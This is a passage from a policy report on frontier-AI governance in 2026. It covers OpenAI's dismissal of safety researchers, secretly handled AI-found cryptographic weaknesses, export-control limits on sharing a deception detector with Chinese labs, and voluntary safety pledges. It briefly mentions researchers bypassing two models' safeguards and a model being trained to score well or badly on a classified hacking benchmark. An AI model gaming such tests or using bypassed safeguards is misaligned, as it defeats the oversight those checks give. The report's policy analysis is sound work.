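Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The two sides give very different reasons for the dismissals.

OpenAI first explained the dismissals publicly on 1 October, saying that the dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it called the matter a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute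 over AI risks*, 2026). It also denied abandoning its commitment to safety (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak reported being told, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang was told that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting and, according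 to the letter, had asked the IT department to remove it. All three denied leaking the story about Astra, which they said had damaged their own work on limits across companies.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published the particulars, which may protect confidential matters but also makes its claim impossible to check. The three researchers have an interest in how their dismissals look. Both sides may be sincere, because according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies on working with outside investigators during the investigation. Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them and still done something his employer thought was clearly forbidden.

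Scientists have not always fared better under government secrecy than under company secrecy. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, after a hearing that the US Energy Department declared flawed in 2022. But Oppenheimer received written charges and could answer them, while an American company can usually dismiss a researcher without giving written charges or a chance to respond. US law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but that protection wouldn't normally cover a technical conversation with an evaluator. The European directive is somewhat broader, since it protects people who reveal a secret to expose misconduct in the public interest.

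This matters for joint research because scientists can't clear every remark in advance. If the company lent its detector to the study, Chinese researchers would soon ask why it failed on a particular model. The company's scientists could give a useful answer only if they knew how much they were allowed to say. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A company joining an international study would need such rules before the first meeting.

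### Weaknesses in encryption

Two months after the dismissals, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that the two companies were keeping a secret with the US government. The companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

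According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. The companies told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

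Reports differ on whether the companies then paused their research. A Reuters story, carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had. By their account, Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. This suggests that the companies had doubts about a pause even if they accepted one.

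The NSA is considering going further, with proposals described to Reuters that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking, which he called "a little bit of special case".

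The findings are therefore subject to both corporate and state secrecy. The companies discovered them with their own models and can protect them as trade secrets, while the NSA's analysis of them is very probably classified. Under the 2009 order, the agency can't simply classify mathematics that a private company owns and controls, and the order also exempts basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Clearances would partly close that gap, because recipients sign a lasting agreement not to disclose classified information. Until clearances are granted, the arrangement depends on the companies' consent and on their wish to stay on good terms with a government that can cause them difficulties.

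American officials already sought control over private cryptography research during the Cold War. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, had tried to patent. The order was lifted within months after protests. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them, and some did.

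### Is a private secret easier to share?

One objection to the original argument is that private control should make sharing easier, because a company needs no declassification. It can publish a method as soon as its managers agree, whereas American officials took more than two years to follow Kurchatov's fusion lecture with a full release of their own. The objection has some merit, since the joint paper on chains of thought needed no treaty or interagency committee.

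The cryptography case is a closer test because Anthropic treated two sets of findings differently. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, and Anthropic published papers on the work. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind the other weaknesses, which affect cryptography now in use. Private control helped in the first case, where publishing did little harm, but in the second the government took a close interest and the companies were left with little real freedom to publish.

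When a state cares about a company's secret, sharing it can be harder than sharing a state secret. A state laboratory needed its government's permission to share a finding, while an AI company's finding may need the consent of both the company and the government. Informal secrecy also lacks some of the safeguards of formal classification. In the United States, anyone can ask an agency to review whether a document still needs to be classified, and historically important records are declassified after 25 years unless an exemption applies. A trade secret has no expiry date, and outsiders have no comparable procedure for challenging a request that the NSA makes in private.

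Officials would probably be less interested in the deception detector than in a way to break codes. Still, intelligence agencies would like to know whether a model is lying, and they might prefer that Chinese developers not know how the test works. If they asked the company to keep the method secret, it would have a good reason not to share it, even if it had been willing to before.

Secrecy of either kind also loses value when other people can make the same discovery. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and the two companies' separate findings support him. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate holds for code-breaking, which nobody outside the laboratories can confirm, the pause has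 used up about two-thirds of the lead it was meant to protect. Similarly, if a Chinese developer would find the method within a few months anyway, the company with the detector would give up only those months of advantage by sharing it now.

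## Export law and safety research across borders

A company willing to give up a few months of its lead would still have to check American export law before explaining the detector to a Chinese laboratory. The law restricts safety research less than is often assumed, particularly if the researchers intend to publish. The rules are much less clear on access to an unreleased model, which a joint study might also need.

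### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting things with both civilian and military uses. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing a design to Shanghai can therefore be an export, just as shipping a machine there is.

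Most exports don't need a licence. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, which may need one depending on where they are going. Companies can send unlisted items to most buyers in most countries, including China, without a licence. The main exceptions concern particular buyers and uses. For example, the bureau's Entity List names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive even ordinary American items. The bureau added Z.ai in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later, so two obvious Chinese partners for a safety study are among the hardest to work with. Because wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, a cautious company lawyer may well forbid a conversation that the law allows.

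An export can also happen inside the United States. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese engineer with a green card doesn't count as a foreign person, and one who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so export law affects which colleagues can discuss technical work with each other.

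### Publication and fundamental research

The regulations do not cover published information, apart from some encryption software. Authors can also share an unpublished manuscript if they intend to make its contents public. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists researchers doing fundamental research and organisers of open conferences among the permitted recipients.

A second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. The results are outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this holds even if no journal accepts the work.

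The exclusion can apply to a company's research, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results become subject to the regulations once the company decides to keep them proprietary. They can qualify again if the company later removes its restrictions on publishing them. Export law therefore applies to the deception detector largely because the company decided not to publish it, a decision it could reverse without any official's consent.

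The exclusion covers a study's findings but not everything used to produce them. If the company lent its secret detector to a joint project that planned to publish, the findings could be exempt while the detector remained subject to the regulations. That might be workable, since being subject to the regulations often means only having to check whether a licence is needed.

### The status of model weights

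In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this through the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, officials would normally have refused licences for recipients outside a group of favoured countries, although regular foreign employees of companies based in those countries were exempt.

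The control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones. This was sensible, because restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download an equally good one.

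The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau removed the text in November 2026, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of late 2026, the control list therefore has no entry specifically for weights.

Commerce can still restrict a single company's models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, including foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use their full hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't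 check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the order's requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange. Global access was back by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

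The order's legal basis was uncertain. One of the provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Commerce applied the order to every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued within two weeks. The order's withdrawal didn't settle whether Commerce had the authority to issue it. Another company that received such a letter would probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

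### Four ways of sharing the detector

Publishing the detection method is the safest course. It requires no licence, even if most of the readers are in Beijing. A government that tried to prevent publication would also face a constitutional challenge, because an ordinary paper explaining how to detect deception is almost certainly speech. Whether model weights are speech is less clear, according to Vagle (2026) in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

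If the company instead sends unpublished code to a Chinese laboratory, it is exporting software, and whether it needs a licence depends on the code and the recipient. The control list has no entry for deception detectors, so the company probably wouldn't need a licence to send one to an ordinary Chinese university, but it would need a licence if the recipient were a laboratory on the Entity List. It would also have to make sure that the code contained nothing the list covers, and it could ask the bureau for a formal classification if in doubt.

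Ownership could soon matter as well. In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but suspended the change that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. If the bureau lets the suspension lapse, a laboratory half owned by a listed organisation could lawfully receive the code on 10 January and need a licence the next day. Anyone planning a study of several months has to allow for such changes.

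Explaining the detector to a Chinese national employed in California is a deemed export, unless that person has a green card or similar status. The bureau has accepted that briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily release the technology in it, but a proper technical explanation would. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to China, so it probably doesn't need one here either. That conclusion is somewhat more certain than the one about the code, because being Chinese doesn't put someone on the Entity List. American employers already have to certify whether a deemed-export licence is necessary when they sponsor a foreign specialist for an H-1B work visa. But if the company knows that the employee will pass the explanation on to a laboratory in Beijing, it has to treat the laboratory as the recipient.

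Giving Chinese researchers access to the model's weights is the least certain of the four. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Since the control list no longer names weights, the company might not need a licence under the published rules. But few lawyers would advise relying on that after June 2026, when Commerce objected to foreigners merely using two models. It would be sensible for the company to ask Commerce first, and it should expect a refusal for a leading unreleased model.

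The researchers might not need a copy of the model, because the company could let them use it on its own computers. The bureau said for years that using software remotely is not an export if the user can't download it and receives no code or controlled technology, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Its opinions to that effect from 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website in June, when Commerce took the opposite position in its letter to Anthropic. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote use, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

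Testing the detector would raise a further difficulty that the older opinions don't address, because researchers would want to see the model's activations, which ordinary users don't see. Activations reveal more about the model than its answers do, though much less than the weights. The company could reduce the legal risk by sharing only the detector's scores.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an AI model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. Under that theory, a joint test of whether a model could help design a weapon might break the law if the model succeeded. A study of deception could avoid this problem by using harmless questions.

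### CoCom and the 1985 directive

Companies had to obey export law during the Cold War too. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris and eventually had 17 members. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that they would not freely sell to communist countries. CoCom had no founding treaty. Each member enforced the lists through its own law and generally needed the others' consent to make an exception for a listed item. The system also depended on companies telling their governments the truth. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary lied on a licence application and sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

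The fusion conference, the academies' exchanges and the Joint Verification Experiment all took place while CoCom's export controls, which lasted until 1994, were in force. Governments could keep advanced machines from the Soviet Union and still let scientists talk, partly because they controlled equipment and industrial know-how much more tightly than published science. Export controls alone are therefore a weak reason to think that AI breaks with the Cold War model of cooperation.

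American officials did try to restrict more scientific communication. In August 1982, shortly before an optics conference opened in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to papers due to be presented there, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them. The same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for very little of this.

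President Reagan largely accepted the scientists' case in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive made it US policy that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify the work instead of discouraging scientists from discussing unclassified results. The directive still shapes practice. Guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, cites it and warns researchers that they lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls if they give a sponsor the power to approve publication or accept limits on team members' citizenship.

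This protection fits AI companies poorly. The directive concerns federally funded work and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, so a method that a company paid for itself and kept secret is excluded on both counts. The export regulations are broader, because a company's work can qualify if the company intends to publish it. Papers from OpenAI or Anthropic about flaws in their models are unrestricted once published, just like a university's papers.

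A paper's status before publication is harder to determine. The regulations let a sponsor check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, and they allow a short delay to protect a patent. But if managers can stop a paper because it would help a competitor, the researchers aren't free to publish, and the exclusion probably doesn't apply until the managers approve. AI companies could avoid this by deciding at the start of a safety project to publish the results. Foreign co-authors could then see drafts with much less legal risk.

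Governments could also extend the exclusion to unpublished safety research, but the reasons behind the 1985 directive only weakly support this. Open publication benefited American scientists along with everyone else, and it let officials read what the Soviet Union was reading. If a company privately explained its detector to one Chinese laboratory, other American researchers would learn nothing and officials might not know what it had shared. A licence with conditions, such as a list of participants and a final report, seems better for that case.

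### Chips, distillation and China's own limits

During 2026 the US government tightened its controls around AI, although not directly on safety research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre if they know it will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already did so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

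Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. That is very small by a frontier developer's standards but more than enough to test a detector on an existing model. A Chinese laboratory training a large model to study how deception develops could exceed the limit.

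The rule doesn't apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because the bureau judged that they pose less of a security threat. Its summary mentions no equivalent exemption for safety research. The omission may not matter much for now, since few safety projects need that many chips and the bureau will consider licence applications case by case. But it suggests that officials either thought joint safety research didn't need an exemption or didn't consider it.

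The dispute over distillation may do more damage to joint studies. Distillation means training one model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

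If distillation transfers a model's abilities, the US government has a better argument for treating access to the model as an export. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can work backwards from it to source code. The security concern is real either way. Safety testing, like distillation, requires thousands of varied questions and a record of the answers, so a company might struggle to distinguish a Chinese partner's tests from an attempt to copy its model. The company could limit the number of questions or have its own staff ask them, though this would make the study less independent.

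The Chinese government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Chinese officials added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave their government a say over the sale. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with export rules. A Chinese company that wanted to contribute an unpublished safety method to a joint study could face a similar review.

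The Chinese government also limits the movement of people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that two founders of Manus could not leave China while officials reviewed the company's sale. Soviet travel limits didn't stop the academies' exchanges. Software research is easier to do remotely than research on a fusion machine, though video calls are a poor substitute for months in the same laboratory. American researchers can also download the weights of many leading Chinese models without the Chinese government's permission.

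### What it would take to lift the controls

Export law is the one restraint on AI companies that governments impose themselves, and they could lift it for a joint study fairly easily. If the deception detector is an unlisted item and the Chinese laboratory is not on the Entity List, the US government may only need to confirm this in writing. For a listed laboratory or a restricted model, it could grant a licence that named the participants, the permitted uses and the security precautions. The Commerce Department took only 18 days in June to impose a worldwide licence requirement on Anthropic's models and then withdraw it.

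For a longer programme, the bureau could write a standing exception so that companies didn't have to apply each time. The regulations already have one for certain exports for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and for the International Space Station, in which Russia is a partner. The bureau can make such a change without consulting the public first. It used that power in November 2026 to extend the suspension of its ownership rule, and the notice took effect the day it was published. The original suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended some of its own export controls, so the two governments have already bargained over such rules.

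Winning political support for a joint study would be harder than completing the paperwork. The bureau doesn't make these decisions alone, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November chip rule. A president who exempted the study would have to defend the exemption to a Congress that was considering stricter chip controls in December, and a successor could cancel it. Congress could also turn against the work itself, as it did during the Cox inquiry. Beijing would have to allow Chinese scientists to take part and Chinese methods to be used. The American company could still refuse to hand over its detector even if it had a licence to do so.

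## Voluntary pledges by AI companies to governments

An export licence would let the hypothetical company share its detector, but other parties could count on its help only if it promised to give it. AI companies have made governments many safety promises since 2023. The value of such a pledge depends on who promised what to whom, who checks that the promise is kept, and what happens if it is broken. Nearly all the pledges concern the company's own conduct or disclosure, and very few include joint research.

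### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, in the joint pledge that Kissinger and Allison welcomed. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights, and "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and each other, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did. Tech Policy Press noted that the commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

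Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether the companies had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest.

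The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average for that commitment is 17% in one part of the study and 23% in another, because Palantir, a data company, has a score of zero in the text and 100% in the tables. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

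These scores are probably too harsh in one respect, since the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments and had good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. But they are too generous on the labelling of AI-generated images and sound, where fourteen companies got full marks, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the average falls to about 47%.

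The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge helps a potential partner identify which companies were already fairly careful, but it's weak evidence that a promise will make a reluctant company take part in something new.

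### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. The 20 included the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. American and Chinese companies therefore made the same promises, although not to each other's governments.

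The Seoul commitments were stricter than the White House ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The law firm Freshfields explains that each company would decide for itself what was intolerable, and that the details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

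Publication is easy to check. The evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signers had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in February 2025 and found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list. A company can publish a policy late or leave out part of what it promised, so the number of failures depends a good deal on the test.

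*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that it often remains unclear whether companies follow the safety frameworks they publish, and proposes that they hire outsiders to check. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to doing so. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before a detailed safety report. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

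In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed similar promises drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the industry ministry. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by red-teaming, explain more about their models' limits and research frontier safety. These commitments are also voluntary, but Chinese officials have many informal ways to punish a company that embarrasses them, so breaking this pledge may well have worse consequences than breaking an American one. That helps the Chinese government if it wants to enforce the promises, but foreign researchers can't rely on it because the companies made no promise to them.

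### Testing agreements

Agreements with government testers go further than the public pledges. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, and all five leading American developers were taking part, according to The State of Brand, a business site.

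UK AISI has made similar arrangements. In December 2025 it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which voluntarily committed to sharing proprietary models, data and ideas and to conducting joint research. The research would cover problems such as monitoring a model's chain of thought, a subject close to detecting deception.

Google DeepMind took fairly little risk in its agreement with UK AISI. UK AISI doesn't sell models, it can keep information confidential, and its researchers have skills the company can use. A Chinese partner's researchers might be equally good, but they would probably have colleagues or friends at a competing developer. The agreement also lets the company stop. Stopping would lose it some goodwill and perhaps bring bad publicity, but the government could not make it continue.

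### The executive order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration prepared its own scheme for the government to test AI models before companies make them widely available. The president withdrew the first draft of the order in May, hours before a signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. He signed a revised order on 2 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

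Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. The NSA director, in consultation with other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

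The 30 days come before the first limited release, not the public release. They are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and stay within the framework. The withdrawn draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The benchmark is classified for good reasons. A detailed test of hacking ability is partly a list of useful attacks, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But outsiders can't tell whether a particular model crossed the threshold, and so can't tell whether its developer should have offered it for review. Gizmodo reported that officials had not published the framework for developers either, and that models released openly would be exempt. Gizmodo says the order required the framework to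 be secret, but the order's text classifies only the benchmarking.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. That clause reassured the industry, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system in which voluntary frameworks exist alongside interventions against particular companies, with few published standards. A developer might reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary review would be unwise. If so, the American government can depend on the scheme somewhat more than its wording suggests, though developers can't know in advance how the government would respond to a refusal.

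The review would do little for the joint study. It concerns hacking, not deception, and the order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and limit disclosure. If the company showed federal testers its detector under those terms, the government would have a new obligation not to share it with Beijing.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for all AI.) The signers were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

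1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

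Large American companies already check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But a financial auditor applies published accounting standards and can lose their licence for doing poor work. The accord has no equivalent standards yet, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The companies had already taken or promised some of its steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House speaker at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated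 a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Both had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

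The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire an auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will apply, and the board committee may hold its first meeting with little to review. The companies also have a lot of discretion over content. The Chinese news site Ifeng, relaying a Semafor report, noted that the "key areas" the new controls must monitor were still not fully defined. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight extends.

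Still, promises with deadlines are easier to check than the ones made in 2023. By February anyone should be able to find out whether six companies have hired auditors. Under a pledge like this, the company with the deception detector would use it as an internal control and let an auditor confirm that it works. The auditor would presumably sign a confidentiality agreement, so neither the government nor any other developer would learn the method.

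### How few pledges reach joint research

The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore signed both autumn pledges, while Google and Meta have signed only the accord and Microsoft has signed only the Paris Call.

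| Pledge | Companies taking part | Who checks | Stated penalty | Furthest level of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16, mostly American | Nobody in particular | None | Disclosure |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20, including 3 Chinese | Nobody in particular | None | Disclosure |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese | The industry alliance, informally | None | Disclosure |
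| Testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI | Leading American developers | Government testers | None, but either side can stop | Joint research with a government |
| June 2026 order | Developers that opt in | The NSA and other agencies | None | Disclosure to the government |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 American | Auditors the companies hire | None | Own conduct |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | None | Disclosure |

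Only the testing agreements clearly reach the third level. The 2023 commitments came close, since they required each company to join a forum that could set up technical working groups. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies the point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but gave only seven the point for a forum that actually shares information on risks. Several pledges also mention safety research, but a company can fulfil that promise with its own staff on its own premises.

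None of these pledges commits a company to joint research with a rival country. The Chinese government cannot hold Anthropic to its promise to the White House, and the White House can release the company from that promise or lose interest in it. A pledge to conduct a joint study would have to name the Chinese partner, and the company would probably want both governments' consent before signing.

### Arguments for and against relying on pledges

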